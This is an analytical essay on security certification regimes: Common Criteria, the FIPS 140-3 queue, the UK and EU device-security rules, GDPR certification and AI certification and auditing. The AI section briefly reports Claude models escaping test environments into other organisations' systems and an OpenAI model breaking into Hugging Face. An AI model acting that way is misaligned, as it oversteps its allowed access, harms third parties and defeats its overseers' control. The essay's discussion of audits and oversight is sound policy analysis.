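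Certificates often last far longer than software should go without an update. For example, sec-certs' *EUCC* list includes a certificate for Cisco network switches running one specific software version. The certificate is valid from December 2025 to December 2030.

The Common Criteria rules handle changes to certified products through a process called *assurance continuity*. The company describes the change and its effect on security in an impact analysis report. If the change counts as minor, the certification body can extend the certificate to the new version by issuing a maintenance update, without another full evaluation. If it is major, the laboratory must evaluate the product again, although it can reuse much of its earlier work. The minor route suits a small repair to the code that reads one type of message, but a company that replaces a firewall's whole encryption library should expect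 a longer wait.

Janovsky and colleagues examined 25 maintenance updates for products in which someone had discovered a flaw after certification. One update left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the user guidance to keep it switched off. Another repaired three flaws three years after certification, although they had been public before the product was first certified. In several cases, a flaw was dismissed as outside the scope of the evaluation, with the reasoning left in the confidential impact analysis report. A customer therefore can't tell whether the company had a good argument or used a narrow security target as an excuse.

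Certification bodies also don't seem to withdraw certificates often when a flaw becomes public. The researchers found 43 certificates that had lasted less than a year, which suggests early withdrawal, but could link only two of those products to a publicly known flaw. Browser makers, by comparison, blocked eMudhra's certificates within days.

### A year in the queue for cryptographic modules

Certification and patching conflict most sharply in the American programme for *cryptographic modules*, the parts of a product that encrypt data, sign messages and generate keys. US federal agencies must buy modules that the government has validated against the FIPS 140 standard, now in its third version. NIST, the US standards agency, runs the programme with its Canadian counterpart.

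A company first hires one of about 23 accredited laboratories to test its module. Lawlor (2025), in *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process*, estimated that testing a simple module took two to four months but that the whole process took about a year, because some 15 government staff had to review every laboratory's report. In September 2025, those staff had 236 modules on their list. Lawlor works for a testing laboratory, which has an interest in faster reviews, but NIST's own specialists, Celi, Calis and colleagues, concede in *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* that review "has struggled to keep pace" with the number of modules and the speed of software releases. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* puts the total cost of a validation at $200,000 or more, which is another obstacle.

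The programme had already tried a quicker review. Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue* reports that by February 2024 only 19 modules had completed validation under the third version of the standard, which had been open to applicants since 2022. The government then offered interim certificates for modules that had been waiting since before 2024. These lasted two years instead of five, and atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* describes them as offering reduced assurance because the review was less rigorous. The government raised uptake by lowering assurance, and was open about doing so. Lawlor thought the measure had not shortened waiting times much.

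Daily records of the government's list, which the sec-certs website keeps, show how long individual modules waited before anyone began to review them:

| Module | Joined the list | Wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Linux 2023 GnuTLS | February 2024 | 384 days |
| Go module, version 1.0.0 | May 2025 | 200 days |
| Intel FNIC Control Plane | June 2025 | 250 days |
| Go module, version 1.26.0 | April 2026 | 80 days |

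These are only a few cases, but the official list supports the trend. On 24 November 2026, NIST's *Modules In Process List* had 182 entries, 54 fewer than fourteen months earlier. Only 12 of the 174 displayed were waiting for a review to begin, and eight of those had waited less than four weeks. The other four, all drives from SK hynix companies, had waited since 2025. A laboratory must pay a fee before review starts, so the government may not have caused those four delays.

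The review and the exchange of comments that follows now take up most of the remaining time. *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*, a vendor's account by Archer (2026), reports that one module reached the government on 19 May. Six months later, reviewers and the laboratory were still resolving comments on it.

Even a shorter process can take so long that new software is released before the old version is certified. Geomys, a company that maintains cryptographic code for the programming language Go, submitted version 1.0.0 of its module in 2025. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* shows that the module spent 344 days on the modules-in-process list. By the time Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 May update* (2026) announced the certificate, Go had moved to version 1.26.0 of the module, which had only just joined the list and was still in the comment stage in November.

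Patches restart part of this process. NIST acknowledges that a federal agency that installs a patch promptly may invalidate its government-validated configuration. Until recently, many agencies and their suppliers chose to keep the certificate rather than patch promptly, because an auditor can easily check a certificate number.

In January 2025 FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US agencies, changed its policy to give priority to repairing known flaws, as its *Focusing on Delivery* (2025) announced. A cloud company may now use the *update stream* of a validated module, meaning later versions that contain repairs but are not yet certified themselves. SafeLogic's *FedRAMP 20x Makes Cryptography Compliance Process Easier* quotes the policy's condition that companies submit major new versions for validation within six months of release.

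FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026) keeps the same approach. Cloud providers in Class D must use a validated module or its update stream. A new encryption method added in an update does not count until the government has validated it.

This is a better rule than requiring agencies to run software with a known vulnerability, but it changes how much assurance the certificate provides. The laboratory tested the starting version, and the agency relies on the developer to make later repairs without introducing new faults. A scheme that works this way should also examine how the developer tests and releases updates. AI models raise the same issue because companies revise them often.

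### What defenders of evaluation can point to

Defenders of these schemes argue that the main benefit comes before the certificate is issued. Laboratory staff find faults while the company can still repair them, and engineers who must explain their design to a stranger often discover mistakes themselves. The argument is plausible but hard to test, because laboratories do not publish the faults they find.

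In late November, about 70 of the 174 modules displayed in the American queue were at the stage where the laboratory and the government settle reviewers' comments. Accredited laboratories had already finished testing those modules, so the government's check is evidently more than a formality. Some comments will concern missing documents and others real weaknesses, but the list does not separate them.

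Another way to judge certification is to look at flaws found later. Janovsky and colleagues used software to match certified products with the main US database of known vulnerabilities. They found at least one flaw for 362 certificates, and 59 per cent of the flaws became public after certification. These figures don't give a failure rate, because the software could match only 13 per cent of certificates to products in the database, and smart-card makers rarely report flaws there. A laboratory also can't be blamed for missing an attack method that nobody had yet invented.

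Products with higher assurance levels tended to have less severe flaws. The correlation between level and severity was −0.28, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means that severity always falls as the level rises. The correlation between severity and the depth of the search for weaknesses was −0.34. The number of flaws was almost unrelated to the level. The researchers call the link with severity strong, though "moderate" would be safer. The link may partly reflect the kinds of companies that seek high levels and the kinds of products they submit, and the study had no comparable group of uncertified products.

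The argument for documentation is stronger. In 2017 researchers disclosed a flaw, known as ROCA, in how certain Infineon chips generated RSA keys, which let an attacker work out a private key from the public one. The chips had passed evaluation at a high level, so this was a serious failure of testing. The flaw affected Estonia's identity cards, which citizens also used to vote online. EU governments had received a confidential warning in June, but it named two other card products and not the chip's maker. Estonia's government did not learn that its own cards were vulnerable until early September, shortly before local elections.

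The public certification documents contained most of the missing information. The reports for the two named cards list the chip inside them and its cryptographic library, and the report for Estonia's card lists a different chip with the same library. Janovsky and colleagues used these reports to trace the connection, although an expert had to notice that the cards shared a library. Their software also linked 16 certificates directly to the flaw and found 119 more that referred to those 16. Without this paperwork, which companies complain about, each customer would have had to ask its supplier.

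## How general security duties become testable requirements

A law that covers every connected product needs detailed requirements like those a protection profile gives a laboratory testing firewalls. Britain wrote a few specific duties into law, while the European Union required broad results by law and asked standards organisations to supply the detail.

### Three British duties

Since 29 April 2024, companies that make internet-connected consumer products for the UK market have had three main security duties. They may not ship devices with a shared or easily guessed password. They must publish a contact for reporting security flaws and state the minimum period for which they will supply security updates.

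The duties come from *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* (2023), regulations made under a 2022 Act. Fieldfisher's *The new UK connected products security regime* points out that the Act contains no security requirements, so ministers can change the requirements without a new Act. A maker that follows certain provisions of EN 303 645, the standard behind many voluntary device labels, counts as compliant.

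These duties are narrow. The maker of a phone-operated door lock must say how long it will provide updates, but there is no minimum, so three months is as lawful as ten years. The password rule also seems not to cover a device that has no password and lets anyone on the home network change its settings.

The regime relies on self-declaration, backed by penalties. Importers and shops may not sell a product without the maker's statement of compliance. According to Cooley's *European Tech Regulation*, fines can reach £10 million or 4 per cent of worldwide revenue, plus up to £20,000 for each day a breach continues, and the authorities can order recalls. Fieldfisher doubts that the authorities could easily enforce the law against companies abroad, where many cheap devices come from.

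Evidence on compliance is thin. The government commissioned DSIT's *Cyber security of consumer IoT*, a study of manufacturers' compliance and awareness, before the duties took effect, so it is more useful as a baseline than as evidence of what the law changed. The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) enforces the law, and its *Consumer connectable product security regulations* (2024) sets out its powers. OPSS's published list of enforcement actions from October 2025 to March 2026 has headings for construction products and product safety, but none for device security. A device security case could appear under product safety, and officials may have settled others with a warning. The official guidance, *Regulations*, sets out a "pragmatic and proportionate" approach that allows for how new the law is.

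OPSS could measure compliance cheaply. It already makes test purchases from online marketplaces for other product rules, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *OPSS Delivery Report 2025-2026*. If its staff bought 200 connected cameras at random, they could check the password duty by unpacking the cameras and the other two duties by reading the makers' websites.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act leaves open

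The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, covers hardware and software from toys to operating systems. Under the *essential requirements* in its first annex, products must, among other things, go on sale without known exploitable vulnerabilities, have secure default settings, receive security updates and resist unauthorised access. CADE's *ETSI opens approval process for 17 standards* explains that the law sets out what manufacturers must achieve, but not all the technical detail they need to achieve it.

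The Act sorts products by how much damage a weakness could do, and the class determines who has to assess the product:

| Class | Examples | Who assesses the product |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Smart bulbs, photo editors | The maker |
| Important, Class I | Routers, browsers, password managers, smart door locks | The maker, if it applies recognised standards that cover the requirements; otherwise an outside body |
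| Important, Class II | Firewalls, tamper-resistant microprocessors | An outside body, or a certifier under an EU scheme |
| Critical | Smartcards, smart meter gateways | A certifier under an EU scheme if the Commission requires it; otherwise as for Class II |

The outside assessor is a *notified body*, an organisation that a national government has reported to the European Commission as competent. Usually, it examines the design and a specimen of the product, and the maker then declares that the units it sells match the specimen.

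The recognised standards are mainly *harmonised standards*. One of three European organisations (CEN, CENELEC or ETSI) writes each standard at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a product that follows it gains a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities must treat the product as lawful on the points the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A maker may use a different method, but must then prove that it works and, for a Class I product, also pay a notified body.

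### One router, from duty to test

ETSI's *Cybersecurity requirements for routers, modems intended for the connection to the internet* (2026) is the 143-page July draft of a standard for a Class I product. The essential requirement on unauthorised access requires appropriate control mechanisms but doesn't mention default passwords. The draft turns this requirement into several clauses, one of which bans default credentials shared between units. The maker can comply by generating separate credentials for each unit in the factory, requiring the owner to create them during setup, or using something other than a password.

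In the matching test, the assessor takes a router in its factory state and reads the maker's documentation to learn which method it uses. If the owner is supposed to create a password, the assessor starts the setup, tries to skip that step and checks that she cannot get in without completing it. She also confirms that no shared default password works. The router fails the test if it fails any of these checks.

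The draft still has gaps of the kind that public comment is meant to catch. The test is meant to confirm that no two routers share a default password, but no step requires the assessor to compare two routers. A maker that printed the same "unique" password on every unit might pass if its paperwork looked right. The pass conditions also require documentation of one of the two password methods, so on a literal reading a router that uses no password would fail, even though the requirement allows such routers.

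Some duties are harder to test. To check for known vulnerabilities, the assessor takes the maker's list of software components and looks each one up in public databases. The result holds only for that day, since someone may publish a new flaw the next morning. According to the draft, makers may also be unable to produce a full list, because their suppliers have no legal duty to provide one.

Elsewhere the draft keeps some of the law's neutrality. A maker can protect stored data through encryption, access controls or any other technical means it shows to be equally good. If it can't show this, the assessor treats the data as unprotected. For encryption, the draft relies on outside lists of sound methods, including the April 2025 edition of a European list. Under ETSI's drafting rules, only the edition named in the standard counts, so when experts remove a broken method from that list, someone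 also has to update the standard.

The draft requires more than the British rules do. A router must require a login on every management interface, and a home router must install security updates automatically unless the owner changes the setting. The EU can require this much because somebody has worked out tests specific to routers. Tests still have to be worked out for browsers, toys, door locks and dozens of other products.

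### When the standards are late

The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* timetable runs to the end of 2027:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 11 June 2026 | Rules on appointing notified bodies take effect |
| 11 September 2026 | Makers must start reporting exploited flaws and serious incidents |
| 11 December 2026 | Governments should have appointed enough notified bodies |
| 30 October 2027 | More standards are due |
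| 11 December 2027 | The Act applies in full |

The reporting duty is already in force and gives makers 24 hours to issue a first warning. The Commission published guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act on 27 July 2026. The guidance runs to more than 80 pages and is not binding, but Jones Day expects authorities and notified bodies to follow it (*EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026).

The standards are behind schedule. The Commission originally wanted the general ones by 30 August 2026 and the product-specific ones by 30 October. In July it proposed two more months for most of them, according to the unofficial guide cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026). The first standard, published on 18 November, covers general principles for managing security over a product's life, so a router maker still needs the router standard.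 The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* puts the number of standards in preparation at more than 30. The German standards body DKE's project list, *CRA-Normungsprojekte* (2026), shows that standards for products ranging from browsers to smart meter gateways were still unfinished in August.

A published standard creates a presumption of conformity only once the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. By the end of July the Commission had cited none under the Act, and its November announcement mentions no citation. SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI launches approval process supporting Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reported that the router draft was one of 17 that ETSI sent to 41 member organisations for approval over the summer. CADE expected that stage to last until November.

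For Class I products, a late standard changes who does the assessment. The legislature considered self-declaration good enough for routers built to a standard, but if the Commission hasn't cited the router standard by December 2027, makers will generally have to go to a notified body. Suppose 1,000 router models that could have been self-assessed under the standard need assessment that year, and 40 notified bodies can each handle 15. Only 600 models would be assessed, and the other 400 could not lawfully go on sale.

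No total of notified bodies appears to have been published yet. Some 300 representatives of assessment organisations attended an event in April, according to the minutes of the European Commission's *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity of Products* (2026), held in June, so there is commercial interest. Every member state plans to use accreditation to check these organisations. But accreditors normally confirm that a laboratory can test to a particular standard, and most of the relevant standards aren't finished. The Commission has suggested interim alternatives. ENISA's *Technical Competence Requirements for CRA Notified Bodies* (2026) describes the general training and experience that assessors need, and leaves the skills specific to each standard for later.

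Without standards, two notified bodies could reach different conclusions about the same router. The Commission has promised a group to coordinate their interpretations, but it will start only once the bodies are operating. Some people at the June meeting expected makers of ordinary products to seek outside assessment voluntarily, which may lengthen the queue.

The EU's security rules for wireless devices took effect in August 2025, a year late, because the standards weren't ready. CEN-CENELEC's *Special Working Group RED Standardization Request* (2024) reports that the group developing them had 227 members, held 65 meetings and received more than 3,000 comments on three draft standards totaling 556 pages. The Cyber Resilience Act needs more than ten times as many standards.

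### A privacy certificate with a modest reward

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, is also technology-neutral. For example, it requires "data protection by design" without prescribing a method. Articles 42 and 43 let a company have its handling of personal data certified. Usually a scheme's owner writes the criteria, data protection authorities approve them, and an accredited body audits the company.

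Certification criteria can spell out general privacy duties, as ETSI's clauses do for router security. *Certification as guidance for data protection by design*, a 2023 paper, examined officially approved schemes and found that some of their requirements describe concrete cases. These can show a company what the general duty means in practice, even without paying for a certificate.

Authorities approved the first GDPR certification scheme in 2022, four years after the regulation took effect. CNIL's *GDPR and Data Protection Act certifications* (2026), a map by the French data protection authority, shows 13 schemes across Europe in January 2026. One was still in preparation, two certify data protection officers and training providers, and the other ten cover companies' handling of data. Seven of those ten are general-purpose, and the others include one for cloud services and one for human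 resources.

There appears to be no EU-wide count of certificates and no official review that measures uptake. The study *Data Protection Certification Mechanisms* lists factors that influence uptake, including cost, quality, reputation and endorsement by authorities.

The legal benefit of GDPR certification is small. A company can use its certificate as evidence that it complies, and an authority must take certification into account when setting a fine. But the certificate creates no presumption of conformity. TechGDPR's *GDPR certification* stresses that a certificate doesn't reduce a company's responsibility or protect it from sanctions, and that the certificate may cover only some of what the company does with data.

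Suppose a payroll company has a 1 per cent chance of a €2 million fine over the life of the certificate, and certification would reduce the fine by a quarter. The certificate would save the company €5,000 on average, which is probably less than an audit costs. To justify the audit, the company would need customers who insist on certification or pay more for it.

Transfers of data abroad may offer a better reason. European companies need a legal basis for sending personal data to most countries outside the European Economic Area, and the recipient's certification and binding commitments can together provide one. On 16 April 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, adopted an opinion on using one scheme, Europrivacy, for this purpose, according to the EDPB's *Certification* page. In *GDPR certification goes global*, Ziegler expects this to make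 transfers substantially easier, though he chairs Europrivacy's board of experts and so has an interest in its success. The certificate also competes with the Commission's model contract clauses, which are free to use.

Both laws leave the detail to other documents, so neutrality alone doesn't explain why privacy certificates have spread slowly. A router maker that follows a cited standard avoids an outside assessment, and its product is presumed lawful. A payroll company that wants a privacy certificate has to pay for an outside assessment, and the certificate is only one piece of evidence that the company complies. I therefore expect router makers to adopt their standard quickly, though none has had the chance yet.

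### Who should write the detail?

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, engineers can replace an outdated test without Parliament having to amend the law, whereas remote signing had to wait for a new regulation. Defenders of harmonised standards can also point out that the people who write them understand the products, and that manufacturers are free to use a better idea if they have one.

Critics object that private organisations decide what the law means in practice. A method left out of a standard is still legal, but its users lose the presumption and, in Class I, the right to assess themselves. Companies therefore have a lot at stake in the wording, but helping to draft it is expensive. The wireless-device group met for about 480 hours in total, so sending one engineer to every meeting at €100 an hour would cost €48,000 before travel and preparation. A large router company can easily afford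 that, but a five-person firm or a consumer group probably can't.

Omissions matter more because the Act harmonises the rules fully. A government that thinks the router standard is too weak can't add its own conditions for selling routers. It can ask for more only in limited settings, such as public purchasing.

The process has some safeguards. The Commission assesses drafts before citing them, and by June some were on their second or third assessment. It has also refused to accept an existing standard for certification authorities, written for the EU's electronic signature law, as sufficient under the new Act. When it cited the wireless-device standards in 2025, it withheld the presumption from products that let owners go without a password. Since 2023, only national standards bodies have been able to make final decisions on standards the Commission requests, which limits the direct influence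 of ETSI's member companies.

Public access has been another complaint. CEN and CENELEC normally sell their standards, so a small company may have to pay to read the most practical statement of its legal duties. ETSI lets anyone download its standards for free. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public interest in access to the standards at issue outweighed the publishers' commercial interests.

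The Commission has been preparing to revise the law on standardisation. In April it expected to publish its proposal in the third quarter of 2026, according to CECE's *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)* (2026). EESC's *Revision of the EU Standardisation Framework* (2026), which covers a March hearing at the EU's advisory committee of employers, unions and other groups, lists speed and wider participation among the aims. These aims partly conflict, because each additional group that comments on a draft takes time. Public money would help small firms and consumer groups participate, but it wouldn't make the process faster.

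Legislators could avoid the most damaging effect of delay by starting the assessment duty for each product class a fixed period, say twelve months, after the Commission cites the relevant standard. Companies that dislike the duty would then have a reason to stall the drafting. The Act partly addresses this by letting the Commission write its own *common specifications* when a standard is missing, and these bring the same presumption. Combining the two would give makers time to prepare without letting them postpone the law indefinitely. In the meantime, a few specific duties like Britain's could apply at once, because testers can check for a shared password without a long technical standard.

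## Certification of AI systems in 2026

Suppose a company in Lyon sells software that ranks job applications. It rents a language model from an American developer and adds its own instructions, data and user interface. A certifier could certify the company's *management process*, meaning the procedures its staff follow to build and supervise AI. It could certify the *system in a stated use*, here the software when an employer ranks applicants with it. Or it could certify the underlying *general-purpose model*, which other customers use to write code, legal letters and poems.

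A certificate for a company's management process, its AI system or the underlying model is weak evidence about the other two. A company with excellent procedures can still release software that marks down applicants who took parental leave. A company without such procedures may release fair software, but its next update may make the software unfair. The model may refuse every request for help with weapons and still rank applicants badly, because the ranking also depends on the company's instructions and data. In 2026, certificates are easiest to get for management processes, European law applies its assessment rules to systems, and the most prominent public concerns are about models.

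### Certifying the organisation

The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an *AI management system*, meaning the policies, roles and routines with which people manage AI. The Lyon company decides which of its activities to include, assesses the risks, considers how its software could affect applicants, makes named people responsible and corrects the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls on subjects such as data quality and information for users. The company may leave some out if it justifies doing so.

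An auditor first reads the company's documents, then interviews staff and inspects records to see whether the company follows them. If company policy requires a bias test for each new version, the auditor asks for the test records but does not normally repeat the test. If the records show that version 7 ranked women lower, but also that a manager reviewed the result and engineers are working on it, the company may well pass because its process worked as described. The certificate lasts three years, with a check at least once a year.

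ISO/IEC 42006, which sets rules for the certification bodies, followed in July 2025. This was nineteen months after the standard itself, so the earliest certificates came from bodies that worked without these rules. They cover what auditors must know about AI and how much time an audit needs. They build on general rules that bar a certification body from selling consultancy on management systems, so it can't earn money by designing procedures that it later approves. More firms are entering the business. *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (isaacobannon, 2026) reported in July 2026 that one American accounting firm had gained its accreditation.

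There appears to be no reliable worldwide count of certificates. Early holders included Amazon Web Services, in November 2024, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in January 2025. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission. These cases do not prove that the auditors made a mistake, because the auditors examined how the company manages risk, not how its models behave. For the same reason, the certificate gave customers no assurance about Claude's conduct.

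The legal benefits of certification are small. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, gave a defence to companies that discovered and fixed their own violations and followed ISO/IEC 42001 or a similar framework, but the defence did not require a certificate. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports that a state task force was already working on changes to the law in 2025. In Europe, ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard, so it brings no presumption of conformity.

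### Who assesses a high-risk system

Malta's AI programme was voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes conformity assessment compulsory for *high-risk* systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use. These uses are listed in Annex III and include hiring, credit scoring, education and border control. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product, such as a medical scanner, that already needs outside assessment under another EU law listed in Annex I.

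Software for an Annex III use can be exempt from the rules if it does only a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs to a standard layout. The Lyon company's software doesn't qualify because it evaluates people individually.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Most Annex III uses, including hiring, credit and education | The maker |
| Biometric systems, such as software that finds a face in a crowd | The maker, if it fully applies harmonised standards that cover the requirements; otherwise an outside body |
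| AI in products covered by Annex I | Usually the outside body that already assesses the product |

The Lyon company therefore assesses itself. It needs a risk management process, suitable data, technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions for employers, human oversight of the ranking, and "appropriate" accuracy, robustness and security. Its staff check the company's quality management, compare the documentation with the legal requirements and confirm that they developed the software as documented. The company then signs a declaration, adds the CE mark that products need for sale in Europe, and registers the system in an EU database.

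Under this self-declaration procedure, most of the uses that European legislators considered dangerous enough for special rules will reach the market without outside examination. Authorities can inspect the file afterwards and order changes or a recall, so a maker who signs a false declaration takes some risk. But an applicant who sees the CE mark can't infer that anyone other than the maker in Lyon has tested the ranking.

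A crowd-scanning system that goes to a notified body gets much closer scrutiny. The body audits the maker's quality management, reads the technical file and can examine the training and testing data. If the maker's tests are inadequate, the body can run its own. It can demand access to the model, including its parameters, only after other reasonable methods have proved insufficient. A certificate lasts up to four years for an Annex III system and up to five for an Annex I product. The body can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the system stops complying, and the maker can appeal.

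### When a changed system needs a new assessment

Any update could in principle make an assessment obsolete, so the Act requires a new one only after a *substantial modification*. A modification is substantial if the maker did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose.

Suppose the Lyon company's documentation provides for monthly retraining, with a test that blocks any version whose accuracy falls below a set limit. Routine retraining then needs no new assessment. If the company replaces the rented model with one from another developer, it must check whether it planned for the change and whether the change affects accuracy, security or anything else the Act covers. If it starts marketing the software for deciding whom to dismiss, the purpose has changed, so it must assess the system again even if the code is unchanged.

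An employer that uses someone else's AI system also takes on the maker's duties if it substantially modifies the system, sells it under its own brand or repurposes it for a high-risk use (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). For example, an office that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants could become legally responsible for the technical file.

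The exception for planned changes solves much of the problem with certified firewalls, where even an urgent repair can leave a customer outside the certificate. But because the maker writes the plan, the Lyon company can describe future changes so broadly that almost any new version counts as foreseen, and no outsider will normally check this before sale. The American developer may also alter the rented model while the Lyon company changes nothing. The Act requires model developers to give companies like this one technical information, and the company's contract with the developer should require notice of changes. The company would still need to rerun its own tests after each change.

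### Later deadlines and missing standards

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. Parliament approved an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in June 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The current dates, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives them in an October 2026 update, are these:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on notified bodies; duties for general-purpose models |
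| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement of the duties for models |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in Annex I products |

The amendment gave makers of Annex III systems sixteen extra months and makers of Annex I products twelve. If a system is already on sale when its rules take effect, they generally apply only if its design later changes significantly, although public authorities face a separate deadline. The Lyon company therefore has some reason to launch in November 2027 rather than January 2028.

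Missing standards were one reason for the delay. In May 2023 the Commission asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems, appeared in October 2026, and the rest were still unfinished. Makers now have a standard for organising their work, but no harmonised standard yet covers how to test whether a ranking is accurate enough.

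Late standards have a different effect here than they do for routers under the Cyber Resilience Act. Without a standard, the maker of a Class I router can no longer self-assess, whereas the Lyon company still can and only has to decide for itself what "appropriate" accuracy means. Two competitors could set accuracy limits of 80 and 95 per cent and both sign their declarations in good faith. A late standard would force only makers of biometric systems to find a notified body.

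*Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Board, which brings together national representatives, had assessment before sale on its agenda on 17 September. It is unclear how many bodies governments have designated for that work. Slow preparation by national governments was another reason for the amendment.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendment's changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only postponed excessive demands on high-risk systems when it should have fixed them. The criticism is partly fair, because the delay helps only if the standards arrive well before the new dates, and CEN and CENELEC missed both earlier deadlines. But enforcing vague requirements without tests would have been worse, because honest makers would have spent money without knowing whether they complied.

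### Duties for models, without a certificate

The Act requires no certificate for a general-purpose model and gives notified bodies no role in approving one. The American developer must keep technical documentation, give information about its model to the companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The Act classes the most capable models as posing *systemic risk*, and presumes that a model is one of them if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must also test for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

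The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises compliance with these duties. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office supervises a company continuously, and nobody issues a document that customers can rely on.

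Under a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, developers of the most capable models agree to let qualified independent evaluators test their models. There are exceptions for models similar to one already shown to be safe and for companies that search but find no suitable evaluator. The second exception is realistic given the shortage of experts, but it makes outside testing easiest to avoid when evaluators are hardest to find. Companies can also decline to sign the code, as Meta did.

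The Commission presents the code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards. However, European Parliament Research notes that only a harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity, and by October 2026 the Commission had not even requested one for models.

### Six companies and their outside auditors

The United States has no comparable federal law. Its main commitment to outside checking is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI), a two-page voluntary document that President Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. Mascellino describes four layers that companies should have: controls that monitor a model's abilities and conduct, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and a board committee that receives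 the reports.

The accord gave no dates. After meeting with the administration's AI task force in early December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a first board committee meeting on compliance. The pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

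An auditor hired at the end of December will therefore start before the company must have any minimum standards. How much the audit can show will depend on the wording of those standards. If a standard is "we have a policy on internet access during tests", the auditor can pass the company after reading the policy. If it is "no model under test reaches the internet without written approval", the auditor can search the network records for violations, and incidents like those at Anthropic would count as failures. Since the standards are internal, each company apparently chooses its own wording, much as a firewall maker writes its own security target.

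The accord also makes the company's controls the subject of the audit. The auditor does not have to declare a model safe, and there is no certificate that a customer could check or anyone could withdraw. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. A company that misses the January deadline would risk embarrassment and perhaps harsher rules later, since the accord says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

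### How independent can the auditors be?

The accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two companies could therefore keep the same promise through audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments and would benefit from formal qualifications, but the accord does not stop a firm from assessing controls it helped design, which the rules for ISO certifiers forbid.

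Auditors without ties to the industry are hard to find because the field is small. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. One example is METR, a non-profit that investigated an incident in which an OpenAI model broke into another company, Hugging Face. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, a safety specialist who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR says that it takes no money from the leading AI companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. In response to such complaints, AI companies and safety officials say that employees of the leading companies are well suited to evaluating what models can do.

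The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group for evaluators, published AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluation. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds several loopholes in it. The standard's check on employment misses people who recently worked for an AI company, used to consult for one or are waiting for a job offer from one. Evaluators must disclose if a competitor owns them, but the standard does not expressly prohibit a competitor from controlling them. It also cannot stop an AI company from rewarding a favourable report with access to its next model.

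Cooling-off periods could address the problem of recent and future jobs, but they would shrink an already small pool of evaluators. Dependence on future access is harder to address, because it would remain even if company funding were banned. An evaluator whose whole business depends on seeing new models has the same reason to be lenient as a laboratory that hopes for four more contracts from a firewall company.

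The terms of access matter as much as who the auditors are. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. At Anthropic they would get access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. The company could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

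This is more specific than anything in the accord. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports objections from Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about thirty AI companies. Chiodo argues that a million documents are as useless as none and that auditors mainly need access to people. But auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with those people may find it awkward to criticise them. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" and expects decisions on redaction to be political and commercial. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) also questions whether Anthropic's plan would produce meaningful oversight.

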